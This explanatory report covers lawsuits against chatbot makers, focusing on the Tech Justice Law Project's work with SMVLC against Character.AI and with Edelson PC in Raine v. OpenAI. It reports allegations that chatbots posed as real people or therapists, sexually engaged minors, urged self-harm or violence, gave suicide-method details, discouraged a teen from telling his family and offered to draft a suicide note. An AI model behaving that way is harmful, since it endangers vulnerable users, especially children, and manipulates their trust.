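# The Tech Justice Law Project's work with the Social Media Victims Law Center and Edelson PC

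## The three organizations and the social media lawsuits that came first

The Tech Justice Law Project (TJLP) is a small American nonprofit that sues the makers of AI chatbots on behalf of people who say the products injured them or killed a relative. The lawyer Meetali Jain founded and directs it. TJLP works with larger plaintiffs' firms as co-counsel, which means they jointly represent the same client in a case. Two of these partnerships are well known. The first, with the Seattle firm Social Media Victims Law Center (SMVLC), began with the 2024 suit that Megan Garcia brought against the chatbot company Character.AI after her son's death. The second was with Edelson PC, a firm known for privacy and technology cases, in the suit that the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine brought against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. That partnership had ended by November 2025, and TJLP and Edelson later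 disagreed in court about how to run the ChatGPT cases.

Much of the legal method in the chatbot suits comes from an earlier wave of lawsuits against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube that SMVLC helped start in 2022.

### A nonprofit and two plaintiffs' firms

Jain trained as a human rights and civil rights lawyer and came to technology through the disinformation around the 2016 presidential election. In the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *EVAP Ep 50 Meetali Jain* (2025), a podcast interview, Jain described giving up full-time policy work out of frustration and seeing more promise in the courts. Industry lobbyists defeated most bills, and the few that passed were immediately challenged on constitutional grounds.

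TJLP was meant to start by supporting cases that private attorneys and state attorneys general already had under way. It would connect them with experts and file amicus ("friend of the court") briefs, in which an outsider to a case presents arguments to the judge. It planned to bring its own cases later, but about a year in, Garcia called looking for an attorney, and TJLP began litigating sooner than Jain had intended. That call came in 2024, so TJLP was founded around 2023. Jain gave no staff numbers or budget. The podcast's host described a nongovernmental organization working with a "collective" of legal experts, advocates, digital rights groups and technologists, so much of the expertise probably comes from people outside TJLP's staff. Nonprofits of this kind usually rely on grants and donations.

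SMVLC is a law firm founded by Matthew Bergman, an asbestos lawyer who had spent some 30 years representing people harmed by toxic chemicals and defective products. He also founded the firm Bergman Draper Oslund Udo. In an interview with Children and Screens, an organization focused on children's use of digital media, Bergman traced SMVLC to the autumn of 2021. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, had just given Congress internal documents about the company's effect on teenagers, and the Surgeon General was warning of a youth mental health crisis. Product liability law holds manufacturers responsible for injuries caused by defective products, and Bergman's idea was to apply it to social media. Each SMVLC client has an individual injury and claim, and Bergman says the firm represents thousands of families.

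Edelson PC made its name with class actions, in which one or a few plaintiffs sue for everyone in the same position. Class actions work well when the defendant has done the same thing to millions of people and each has lost a little. According to the legal publication Lawdragon, Jay Edelson's best-known win is a $650 million settlement with Facebook. The company had built templates of users' faces to suggest photo tags, which the suit claimed violated an Illinois law on biometric data. A series of suits against online "social casinos" went badly until the firm submitted an iPad with the apps on it for the court to try. Recoveries in those cases are now close to a billion dollars. The firm also has an in-house laboratory of computer forensic engineers, who vet and propose cases. Edelson set it up after losing a large case in which the other side understood the technology better.

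Plaintiffs' firms in these cases generally work on contingency, so the client pays nothing at the start. If the case produces money, the firm recovers its expenses and takes an agreed share, commonly between a third and 40 percent. Otherwise, it gets no fee and usually is not reimbursed for what it spent on experts, depositions and document review. In a class action, the judge has to approve the fee. At a rate of one third, a $6 million verdict would bring $2 million in fees, which all the firms involved would divide only after the defendants had exhausted their appeals.

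A single case of this kind rarely justifies years of work, but the same documents, experts and legal rulings can serve thousands of clients, so these firms look for clients in volume. Graham (2026), in *‘You may be entitled to compensation’*, reported that advertisements for plaintiffs, some of them on social media, had multiplied after two large awards against social media companies. SMVLC puts a form for a free case review beneath its own news posts. Edelson emphasizes the risk of untested claims. By its account, other firms avoid them because they are hard to value, but a first loss before a jury would cost the defendant far more than one ordinary judgment, and Edelson factors the defendant's fear of that loss into the settlement amount. With either approach, a contingency firm can sustain a long case that a grant-funded nonprofit probably could not sustain alone.

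### Suing over the design

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 was the main obstacle to every such suit. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Starting with *Zeran v. AOL* in 1997, courts read it broadly. If a plaintiff's injury involved another user's post, the judge usually dismissed the case before discovery, when each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Plaintiffs in those cases never saw what the company knew about its own product.

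The design theory is an attempt to walk around that obstacle. It goes roughly like this:

1. The plaintiff picks out features that the company built: endless scrolling, autoplay, "likes", streaks that reward daily use, notifications, weak age checks.
2. The plaintiff says these features are unsafe as designed (a design defect), and that the company knew or should have known of the danger and told nobody (a failure to warn).
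3. The injury comes from compulsive use, which the features produce whatever happens to be on the screen.
4. The company could have fixed the features without removing a single post. The duty it broke is therefore a manufacturer's duty of reasonable care, and Section 230, which concerns publishers, does not apply.

The companies also argue that the First Amendment protects arranging and recommending posts, because doing so is editorial judgment. In *California Jury Finds Meta and Google Liable in Social Media Addiction Case*, Bergman told Hepburn that a lawsuit can involve speech and still go forward, as defamation and workplace harassment cases do. He also doubted that an algorithm's output is speech at all when no human exercised judgment over it. The Supreme Court has not settled that question. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the majority treated some content curation as protected expression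 but expressly declined to address feeds that respond only to how users behave.

The third step is the most open to challenge, because an endless feed wouldn't hook anyone without content, and some of the worst facts in these cases are about content. Bergman's own examples include platforms that sent suicide videos to teenagers. When a family sues over a death linked to such videos, the companies invoke Section 230, and Bergman concedes that they sometimes win.

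Others had sued over the design of online platforms before SMVLC, although Bergman told Children and Screens that "No one did it before we did". In *Herrick v. Grindr*, a man argued that a dating app's defective design had let a former partner send a stream of strangers to his home. He lost in a federal appeals court in 2019. The later cases rely on *Lemmon v. Snap*, which concerned three young men who died in a car crash in Wisconsin. Shortly before the crash, one of them had opened a Snapchat filter that displays the user's speed. The parents said that users widely believed Snapchat would reward them for passing 100 miles an hour. The trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, revived it in May 2021. The judges reasoned that the parents were suing Snap as the designer of a product, and that Snap could have met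 its duty without monitoring or changing anything its users posted. But they said the parents could not blame Snap for publishing other people's speeding posts. SMVLC opened some months after that ruling, and it can fairly claim to have extended the argument from a single unusual feature to the ordinary workings of the largest platforms.

Whether the argument would stretch that far came before two judges in the autumn of 2023, and they answered differently.

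In federal court in Oakland, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled on the platforms feature by feature, although both sides had asked her to rule on them as a whole. She let the plaintiffs proceed with claims about poor parental controls, missing tools for limiting one's own time, obstacles to deleting an account, weak age verification and unlabeled filters that alter appearance. Section 230 barred the design claims about recommending children's accounts to adult strangers and about the two features that figure most in the public case against social media, endless feeds and algorithms that promote compulsive use. Section 230 also protected notifications about other users' posts, and the First Amendment protected notifications about the companies' own content. The failure-to-warn claims survived.

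In Los Angeles, state Superior Court Judge Carolyn Kuhl dismissed the product liability claims because she did not think that law fit something as intangible as a social media platform. But she allowed claims for ordinary negligence, and she read Section 230 more favorably to the plaintiffs, ruling that it did not bar claims over features that did harm regardless of what the user was watching. These rulings made Los Angeles the better place for plaintiffs to try an addiction case.

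### Two sets of coordinated cases

There were two judges because the cases are in two court systems, federal and California state. Both systems can group similar suits under one judge without merging them into a class action. In federal court this is called multidistrict litigation (MDL). A panel of judges sends similar cases from around the country to a single judge, who handles everything before trial. In October 2022 the panel sent the social media cases to Gonzalez Rogers. California groups state suits filed in different counties through a Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP), and Kuhl oversees the one for social media. A plaintiff can often keep a case in state court when the defendant is a company from that state, as Meta and Google are in California.

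In both devices, every plaintiff keeps a separate claim and separate damages, but the plaintiffs share the expensive parts of the litigation. One round of discovery serves everyone, one judge decides the recurring legal questions, and the court appoints lead counsel, a group of lawyers who run the common work for all the plaintiffs. An individual family's own lawyer may have little say in that work. The judge then sends a few cases to trial as bellwethers, or test cases, whose verdicts do not bind the other plaintiffs. Bergman told Hepburn that both sides learn from these trials what drives liability and damages, in the hope of reaching a settlement for the whole group.

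Discovery took about three and a half years, by Bergman's count, and gave plaintiffs the internal documents they had never been able to obtain.

### The K.G.M. verdict

Kaley, a 20-year-old woman identified in court papers as K.G.M., was the plaintiff in the first Los Angeles bellwether case to reach a jury. She started using YouTube at nine and later joined Instagram, Snapchat and TikTok. She developed depression, anxiety, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. Snap and TikTok settled before trial, leaving Meta and YouTube as the defendants.

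According to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), YouTube argued that it is not a social media platform, and both it and Meta repeatedly questioned whether the evidence was straying into matters that Section 230 protects. The plaintiff's lawyers focused on features such as autoplay. According to Bergman, who opposed the companies, their main defense was that a hard childhood and a difficult mother explained everything. The lawyers answered with an internal Meta study, which they called the Myst document. It had found that children with existing mental health problems or in poor circumstances were more likely to become addicted and to be harmed by it.

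After more than 40 hours of deliberation, a majority of the jurors found in March 2026 that both companies were negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in Kaley's injuries. They awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and another $3 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant. Bergman says this was the first time a jury had held a social media company responsible for harm to a young person's mental health.

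In *Matthew P. Bergman Joins The Tech Oversight Project for Fireside Chat* (2026), the Social Media Victims Law Center (SMVLC) credits the verdict to itself "and counsel", but lawyers from another firm led the trial. Mark Lanier, a Texas trial lawyer, was Kaley's lead attorney, and the Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation* credits its managing attorney, Rachel Lanier, with co-leading the trial team. Bergman was one of the plaintiff's lawyers, and SMVLC had spent four years pressing the theory that the jury accepted. That division of labor, with one firm developing the cases and another trying them, is common in mass litigation. Rachel Lanier now also helps lead the coordinated ChatGPT cases in California.

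The verdict is not final. Kuhl refused a new trial in June 2026, and Meta and YouTube each filed a notice of appeal in July. A jury and a trial judge have accepted the theory that negligent design can support damages for addiction, but no appellate court has ruled on it yet.

No second Los Angeles jury has reached a verdict either. The next bellwether trial, for two teenagers identified as S.J. and K.D.B., got as far as jury selection. Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* reported that Meta settled during that process, and CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* reported that Snap, the last defendant, settled on November 2. Lanier was lead counsel in that case too.

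The companies have also settled federal cases. A Kentucky school district's claim was due to go to trial in the summer as a bellwether for some 1,200 others, but all four companies settled first. In August, in the second week of a trial in Oakland, Meta agreed to pay dozens of states up to $18 billion and to change how its platforms work, according to AsiaOne's *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). The sums in the private settlements are often confidential, so outsiders cannot tell what an individual claim is worth. By mid-November more than 9,000 cases were still pending, according to International Business Times' *Social Media Companies Continue To Settle Lawsuits For Millions* (2026). SMVLC continues to file new cases, and in July it sued on behalf of the families of four teenagers who had died.

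### TJLP before 2024

SMVLC went directly from social media cases to chatbot cases. Bergman said in the spring of 2026 that the firm had been moving into chatbots for about a year and a half, which puts the start at roughly the time of the Garcia suit. The evidence that TJLP came to the partnership through social media cases is thinner. In describing TJLP's first year, Jain names no social media case that it supported and does not mention SMVLC. Her account doesn't rule out an amicus brief or an earlier acquaintance, but it doesn't support the idea that the partnership grew out of shared work on social media.

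Jain did share Bergman's view that the place to intervene was in how a company designs its product, though she had reached it through different work. Around 2018 and 2019, at a different nonprofit, she helped document hate speech on Facebook against Muslims in the Indian state of Assam. Her team sent the company spreadsheets of posts. Facebook would take down perhaps a third, and new ones kept appearing. The experience convinced Jain that chasing content was hopeless.

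## The Character.AI cases with the Social Media Victims Law Center, 2024 to early 2026

Megan Garcia's call gave Jain a chance to act on that conviction, though Jain had to look up the kind of product involved. Garcia, a lawyer, had lost her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, to suicide in February 2024. After his death, she discovered his long conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters, celebrities and professionals.

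### How the two firms came together

Garcia first contacted Jain in May 2024, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *'Social media on steroids'* (2026). Jain told the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect that, at the time, the word "chatbot" suggested the stiff customer-service programs of some years earlier. Of the organizations Jain then called, a youth group was the one that already knew about Character.AI, because its members' friends were using it.

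SMVLC was involved by July 2024. In a November 2025 petition about their later ChatGPT cases, included with the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), the two firms wrote that they had been investigating and litigating chatbot harms since that month. This is consistent with SMVLC lawyer Laura Marquez-Garrett's recollection, in the Social Media Victims Law Center's podcast episode *When AI Hurts* (2025), that she first heard about Sewell after two and a half years in this work. She began that work in January 2022, according to Seton Hall Law's short biography *Laura Marquez-Garrett*.

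Neither firm appears to have explained publicly who approached whom, and Garcia may have found SMVLC herself, since the firm advertises for clients. TJLP probably wanted a partner because it had never brought a case of its own and was about to sue Google. SMVLC had a tested legal theory, lawyers who had filed hundreds of similar complaints, and a way to pay for years of litigation.

The Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in federal court in Orlando on October 22, 2024. They describe it as the country's first wrongful-death suit against an AI company. The defendants were Character Technologies, which makes the Character.AI app, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, Google, and Google's parent company, Alphabet.

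### Who did what

Bergman signed the complaint for SMVLC and Jain signed it for TJLP. The signatures do not show who drafted which part.

Client contact is the best-documented part of Jain's role. When Garcia learned that users had made Character.AI chatbots of her dead son, she phoned Jain, who logged in and talked to one. Campbell (2025) reported in *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot* that Jain was also on the phone with Garcia when the main ruling in the case came out. The two gave a joint interview for *Is a Chatbot Responsible for her Son's Death?* (Machines Like Us, 2025). Jain estimates that about 250 people have contacted TJLP about chatbot harms since Garcia did, which makes the nonprofit a source of possible new cases.

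TJLP also did policy work. In a note beneath its post of the complaint, it mentions the lawsuit together with "our advocacy work with regulators", which it did with the Young People's Alliance and others. After the main ruling, TJLP wrote a memo on its legal implications, and Jain issued a joint statement with the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns on the design of social media and AI.

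SMVLC's contribution is clearest in the experience and work of its lawyers. Before joining the firm, Marquez-Garrett spent twenty years at large law firms, specializing in electronic evidence and forensic investigation, which is useful experience for a case whose central evidence is a chat log. Marquez-Garrett has filed more than 600 complaints against technology companies since joining SMVLC. Bergman and Marquez-Garrett also tested the app themselves, and reported that the characters engaged with them inappropriately even after they said they were children. This suggests that SMVLC led on product liability and carried most of the expense, but the firms have not disclosed how they split the work, the costs or any fee.

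Bergman and Jain both commented in *New Federal Lawsuit Reveals Character.AI Chatbot's Predatory, Deceptive Practices*, the Tech Justice Law Project release announcing the suit. Bergman accused the developers of marketing a harmful product to children without basic protections. Jain made the broader claim that "the deception is by design, and the platform itself is the predator."

The release also introduced the Center for Humane Technology as expert consultant. In its *Litigation Case Study*, the Center describes training and briefing the lawyers on how Character.AI's technology works, and researching the app's design and the psychological risks of similar chatbots. It also helped shape the public argument that a race to build more powerful AI had led the company to neglect safety, and it took the case to policy audiences such as the European Commission and a conference of state attorneys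 general. The Center calls itself a consultant to the lawyers, which is a different role from testifying expert. A testifying expert who had campaigned for one side in this way would face hard questions in front of a jury, so any trial would probably have needed other experts.

Two more firms, Normand PLLC and McKool Smith, joined on the plaintiff's side. Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* (2024), a listing of the firms in the case, included Normand but not McKool Smith as of the summer of 2025. A later copy has both. Normand is an Orlando firm and was probably the local counsel that out-of-state lawyers usually need. McKool Smith is a national trial firm that joined as the case was heading into discovery, so the plaintiffs may have wanted more capacity for a trial. Neither copy lists TJLP, even though Jain signed the complaint, so the listing is not a reliable guide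 to who was working on the case.

### What carried over from social media, and what changed

Sewell's therapist, who did not know about Character.AI, thought social media was causing his troubles. The lawsuit also resembles a social media complaint. In both, a minor uses an app compulsively, withdraws from family and school, and comes to harm, and the parents blame features that the company chose. Garcia's main claims were strict product liability for design defect and failure to warn, along with negligence and wrongful death. She also sued for unjust enrichment, intentional infliction of emotional distress and violation of Florida's consumer-protection law.

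Social media complaints attack endless feeds and notifications, but Garcia's attacked anthropomorphic design, meaning everything that makes the software seem like a person. The characters stammered and wrote "Uhm", showed the moving dots of someone typing, and often insisted that they were real. One that Sewell talked to posed as a licensed therapist. Until August 2024, the app was rated suitable for twelve-year-olds. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Garcia (2025) added two more features, flattery that constantly mirrors a child's emotions and a memory that builds a psychological profile.

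The larger change is that the company's own model wrote the harmful messages on Character.AI. By contrast, a social media suit has to separate the platform's design from its users' posts to get past Section 230. The complaint, posted as Tech Justice Law Project's *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies et al* (2024), states that Character.AI "is not a social media product" and calls it an "information content provider", the law's term for whoever creates or develops content. Section 230 covers only other people's content, so on this reading it does not protect the company.

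This also let the plaintiffs ask for things that social media plaintiffs avoid. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against Character.AI Over Teen's Suicide* lists the court orders Garcia wanted, including filtering of harmful content, warnings to parents and limits on using children's data to train models. A demand that Instagram filter its users' posts would face a Section 230 defense.

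Users help shape what the chatbots write. Anyone can create a character by giving it a name, a description and a definition, and the person chatting steers the conversation. The plaintiffs alleged that even these custom characters depend mainly on the company's programming and training data. A defendant could still argue that a user supplied the part that caused the harm, and that argument would be stronger if the user's instructions were more detailed.

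Character.AI and its codefendants argued that the First Amendment barred every claim and that the app was not a product. They did not make Section 230 their main defense.

### The ruling of May 2025

Judge Anne Conway rejected most of the motions to dismiss on May 21, 2025. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. Conway did not find that the app had caused Sewell's death or that it was defective.

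She let the product liability claims go ahead, but with a limit. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* explains that the app counts as a product so long as the defect lies in its design and not in the ideas or expressions within it. Bergman's partner Marquez-Garrett later summarized the ruling as calling the app a product under Florida law. The limit matters because some of the worst evidence in the case is what the characters said. Shortly before Sewell died, one of them urged him to come home to it. The plaintiffs would have had to persuade a jury that the injury came from a design that made such messages foreseeable, and not from the message itself.

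Even so, the ruling went further than Judge Kuhl's 2023 decision on social media, which had rejected product liability.

The speech ruling was narrower than either side's supporters made it sound. Character.AI had argued that its users have a right to receive what its chatbots produce. In the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), Conway first decided a preliminary point for the company: it may assert its users' First Amendment rights, much as a beer seller had once been allowed to assert the rights of young male customers. But the company still had to show that the output was speech. It had offered comparisons with video games and social media, which do have constitutional protection, without explaining how a chatbot resembles them in the ways that matter. Conway wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech",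 and that she was not prepared to hold that they were "at this stage". (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI system that powers these chatbots.)

Judge Conway therefore left open whether chatbot outputs are speech. On its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, TJLP says that the judge "correctly concluded" that these outputs lack the human intent needed for speech. Conway did not reach that conclusion, though TJLP would like a court to adopt it.

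Google also had to stay in the case, on two grounds. At Google, Shazeer and De Freitas had developed a chatbot model called LaMDA, which the company refused to release to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left to found Character.AI in 2021, and in August 2024 Google hired them back in a $2.7 billion licensing deal. Garcia alleged that Google had built the first version of Character.AI's model and then supplied the specialized computing the app needed to exist. If so, Google might be liable as the maker of a component, provided it took a substantial part in fitting the component into the finished product.

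The other ground was aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing. Conway thought Google's internal research on the dangers of its own chatbot models could support an inference that it had such knowledge. She also contrasted Google's tailored services with ordinary Twitter accounts, which the Supreme Court had found too generic to make Twitter liable for helping a terrorist group. Google disputes the whole account, and a spokesperson said in ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* that Google never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's model.

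Garcia lost the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress because Conway did not consider the alleged conduct outrageous enough, according to MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025). Alphabet left the case at Garcia's request. The founders argued that a Florida court had no power over them personally. Conway kept them in the case for the time being and gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence on that point before they could raise it again. The Center for Humane Technology is therefore wrong to claim that the judge "pierced the corporate veil", which would mean holding the founders answerable for their company. One founder renewed the objection in August, and Garcia's lawyers were still opposing it in December.

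### The free-speech objection

A month after the ruling, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, asked Conway to grant Character.AI's request for an immediate appeal. A defendant normally has to wait until a case ends to appeal a decision like hers, but a judge can make an exception for a debatable legal question whose answer could significantly shorten the case.

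FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argued that Conway wrongly began by presuming that a model's output expresses nothing. Developers code, train and fine-tune a model to produce the outputs they want, and FIRE regards those choices as expression, along with the choices users make in guiding the conversation. FIRE's page on the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, compares AI output to expression that people create with any other tool. FIRE also warned that the ruling could stand for years before a higher court reviewed it.

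Garcia's lawyers had already responded in March, when they opposed the motions to dismiss. Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* quotes the central passage. The issue, they wrote, was "not simply" that a chatbot had sent a boy sexual material and encouraged his suicide, but that the defendants had designed a chatbot they knew, or should have known, would do such things. They also denied that the output was speech.

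If a chatbot's messages are the developer's own expression, as FIRE says, the developer will find it hard to claim Section 230 protection for them as somebody else's. The plaintiffs call the company a provider of content while denying that the content is speech, but these positions are more compatible than they seem because Section 230 refers to "information", which need not be protected expression. FIRE's objection is still serious. People use chatbots to read about politics, religion and medicine, and a rule that put all chatbot output outside the First Amendment would let a government restrict answers it disliked. A court could avoid that result by treating the output as speech and still allowing claims over foreseeable injury to a child, just as courts already allow defamation claims over speech. Conway didn't need to adopt that approach to let Garcia's case continue.

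The legal scholar Eric Goldman was skeptical for a different reason. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he wrote that he expected the decision to attract more plaintiffs' lawyers, and suggested that early wins of this kind might turn out to be false hope.

### The cases that followed

The second lawsuit had come earlier, in December 2024. Two Texas families alleged that Character.AI's chatbots had sexually abused their children and encouraged self-harm and violence, including killing parents who limited screen time. The lawyers clearly worked from the Garcia papers. The first page of the *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024) still carries the Florida case number. The new complaint makes the point about authorship more bluntly, in a heading that describes the app's characters as under the company's control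 and "Not Third Parties".

SMVLC filed three more suits on September 16, 2025, in Colorado and New York, this time with McKool Smith. One was for the family of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old who died by suicide in 2023 after repeatedly telling a Character.AI chatbot that she planned to. The other two were for surviving girls. According to the Social Media Victims Law Center (2025), the families also accused Google of misleading parents through a Play Store rating that presented the app as safe for 13-year-olds. That claim concerns what Google itself told parents, so it does not depend on how a court classifies chatbot output.

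TJLP's role in these later suits is uncertain. SMVLC's September announcement mentions McKool Smith but not TJLP. Two months later, in a petition to the Superior Court of California, SMVLC and TJLP said they had "collectively" taken on five more families after Garcia, and counted six pending Character.AI cases as theirs. The two Texas families and the three from September make five, so their count must include the McKool Smith suits. TJLP may have joined those suits after they were filed, or the firms may have been adding up their separate clients.

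Garcia testified in the Senate the same day, September 16. Another mother suing Character.AI testified anonymously as Doe (2025). She accused the company of fighting to keep her lawsuit "out of public view" and of making her son sit for a deposition while he was in a mental health institution, against his treatment team's advice. She was describing her opponent in an active lawsuit, but her account shows how litigation can burden an injured child.

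### A settlement without a trial

On January 7, 2026, court filings showed that the parties had agreed to settle. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy) counts five cases: Garcia's and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas. The firms' count of six probably treats the two Texas families separately. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) describes the agreement as "in principle", and the terms were not available when it was announced.

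Nearly a week later, SMVLC and Character.AI said in a joint statement that the families would continue their education and advocacy work, and that Character.AI had taken "innovative and decisive steps" on AI safety and teenagers. In 2024 Bergman had accused the company of refusing even basic protections. Character.AI had since changed its product, and in the autumn of 2025 it said it would stop letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots. But praise for a defendant is a common condition of settlement, so the wording is weak evidence of what SMVLC thought of the changes. Duffy names only SMVLC and the company as parties to the statement, although Jain had been Garcia's lawyer from the start.

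Settling let the companies avoid a public trial. *Character AI, Google avoid risks by settling US case over chatbot safety* (Miller, 2026) contrasted this with the position of social media companies, which were then weeks away from one. For the families, settling ended depositions and presumably brought money, without the risk of losing to a First Amendment defense on appeal. The families remained free to campaign. American legal ethics rules leave the decision to settle to the client, so TJLP could not have held out for a verdict even if it had wanted one.

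A nonprofit that sues to change the law gives up more in such a deal than a contingency firm does. No jury decided whether a humanlike chatbot is defective, and no judge ordered the safeguards that Garcia had requested. Whatever the plaintiffs obtained in discovery did not come out at a trial, unlike Meta's internal studies, which later did in Los Angeles. The claims against Google, perhaps the most useful for future cases against large investors in AI startups, never got past the stage at which a judge assumes the allegations are true.

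The settlement left Conway's ruling in place and removed the chance that a higher court would reverse it on appeal. TJLP and other lawyers can cite the ruling, though other judges do not have to follow a decision by a single trial court.

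## Raine v. OpenAI with Edelson PC, summer to autumn 2025

In August 2025, three months after Conway's ruling, TJLP sued OpenAI over another teenager's death, this time with Edelson PC. The suit built on TJLP's work in the Character.AI cases, which settled much later.

### How the case reached the two firms

Adam Raine, of Orange County, California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents searched his phone for an explanation and found months of conversations with ChatGPT. His father had expected to find Snapchat discussions, an internet search history or "some weird cult", according to Fox News. A friend suggested a lawsuit and put the family in touch with Jain, according to a New York Times account excerpted in the Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP in the News*.

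In the November 2025 petition, part of the Superior Court of California file, TJLP said that over the summer it investigated and began preparing the first lawsuit against OpenAI, building "in large part" on the findings and claims from the Character.AI litigation. It said it then joined with Edelson as co-counsel. When Lawdragon asked Jay Edelson whether he seeks out his cases, he replied that "the Adam Raine case came to us", but he did not say who brought it. The two accounts are consistent if TJLP brought the case to his firm.

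Neither organization seems to have explained why TJLP chose Edelson over SMVLC, its partner against Character.AI. Edelson could offer an office in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based, and its own forensic engineers. It was also already representing publishers in a copyright class action against another AI company, Anthropic.

The two firms filed the case in San Francisco on August 26, 2025. (The petition misprints the year as 2026.)

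### What the Raines alleged

Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. In the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), his parents said he began to confide in it about anxiety and numbness, and then about suicide. By March he was spending nearly four hours a day on it. They alleged that ChatGPT gave him detailed information about methods, discouraged him from letting his family see the danger he was in, offered to help write a suicide note, and never ended a conversation.

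By the lawyers' count, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. They reported that OpenAI's moderation software, which scores messages for dangerous content, flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence. The last photograph Adam uploaded showed his preparations, but the software gave it a self-harm score of zero.

The Raines presented these scores as a record OpenAI's systems had made in real time. But discovery had not begun by mid-November, so the lawyers probably ran the chat history through the version of the software OpenAI offers outside developers. If so, the scores are better evidence of what OpenAI could have detected than of what anyone there knew.

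The version of ChatGPT that Adam used ran on GPT-4o. The Raines alleged that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, moved the model's launch up to May 13, 2024, to beat a Google event by a day, and that this cut months of planned safety testing to one week. They also cited figures that OpenAI published in August 2025. GPT-4o had a perfect score on requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked a single question, but scored only 73.5 percent over longer exchanges. That gap supports the design claim because Adam's conversations were long, but the figures don't establish that OpenAI knew of the gap in 2024.

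OpenAI answered in court on November 25. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. OpenAI argued that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that by his own account his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it.

The Raines' complaint partly supports this. In it, they quote Adam telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, and they acknowledge that the chatbot sometimes added crisis resources. Neither fact defeats the case by itself. The Raines have to prove that the product was a substantial factor in his death, not that it was the only one. But much will depend on the full chat history, which the family declined to share with the New York Times.

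### What came from Garcia and what was new

The complaint has seven claims. Four are product claims: strict liability for design defect and for failure to warn, and negligence on the same two grounds. The fifth is for unfair business practices under California law. The sixth, wrongful death, covers the parents' own loss. The seventh is a survival action, which lets them pursue the claims Adam could have brought had he lived, including for his suffering before death.

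Most of this follows Garcia's suit, as does the description of the defect. The Raines blamed humanlike language, flattery, a memory that stored personal details, and replies written to prolong the conversation. They did not claim intentional infliction of emotional distress, a claim Conway had dismissed from Garcia's suit in May.

The Center for Humane Technology describes Raine as the first case over chatbot harm from a general-purpose AI product. Character.AI sold conversations with invented people, while ChatGPT also helps with schoolwork, as it had helped Adam with geometry and Spanish grammar. The difference could matter under California law, which has two tests for a defective design. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and the second if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. On the second test, OpenAI can point to more benefits than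 Character.AI could.

The Raines' best answer is that the safer design already existed. ChatGPT refuses requests for the full text of copyrighted books, and they argued that OpenAI could have made it refuse questions about suicide methods just as firmly. This would not make ChatGPT less useful to a student doing homework.

The unfair-practices claim also took a new approach by relying on California's criminal law against encouraging suicide and its licensing rules for psychotherapists. The plaintiffs argued that OpenAI was practicing psychology without a license because ChatGPT used a therapist's methods on Adam, such as open-ended questions and displays of empathy.

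Garcia had already sued the two founders of Character.AI as individuals. The Raines sued Altman, who they said had personally overruled safety staff asking for more time. They also sued up to ten unnamed employees and ten unnamed investors, as placeholders for people they hoped to identify later. Suing the investors was more ambitious. Garcia had accused Google of supplying technology to Character.AI, but the Raines accused OpenAI's investors of pressing for an early launch, and they would need evidence of what each one did. TJLP later played down the novelty in the November petition, where it and SMVLC called the absence of such placeholders from their own new suits "a difference of timing, at best".

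Suing in California avoided a dispute that arose in Garcia's case, where Character.AI's founders objected that a Florida court had no power over them. Altman lives in California and could hardly make that objection there. He had also told a Senate hearing in 2023 that Section 230, a possible defense for OpenAI, was not "even the right framework" for its product, according to a Semafor passage that TJLP reprinted. That remark doesn't bind a court, but it would be awkward for the company to argue the opposite.

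Besides damages, the Raines asked for court orders requiring age verification, parental controls, automatic termination of conversations about suicide methods, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. They also wanted OpenAI to delete models built from minors' conversations obtained without proper safeguards, which could affect everyone who uses those models.

### Who did what

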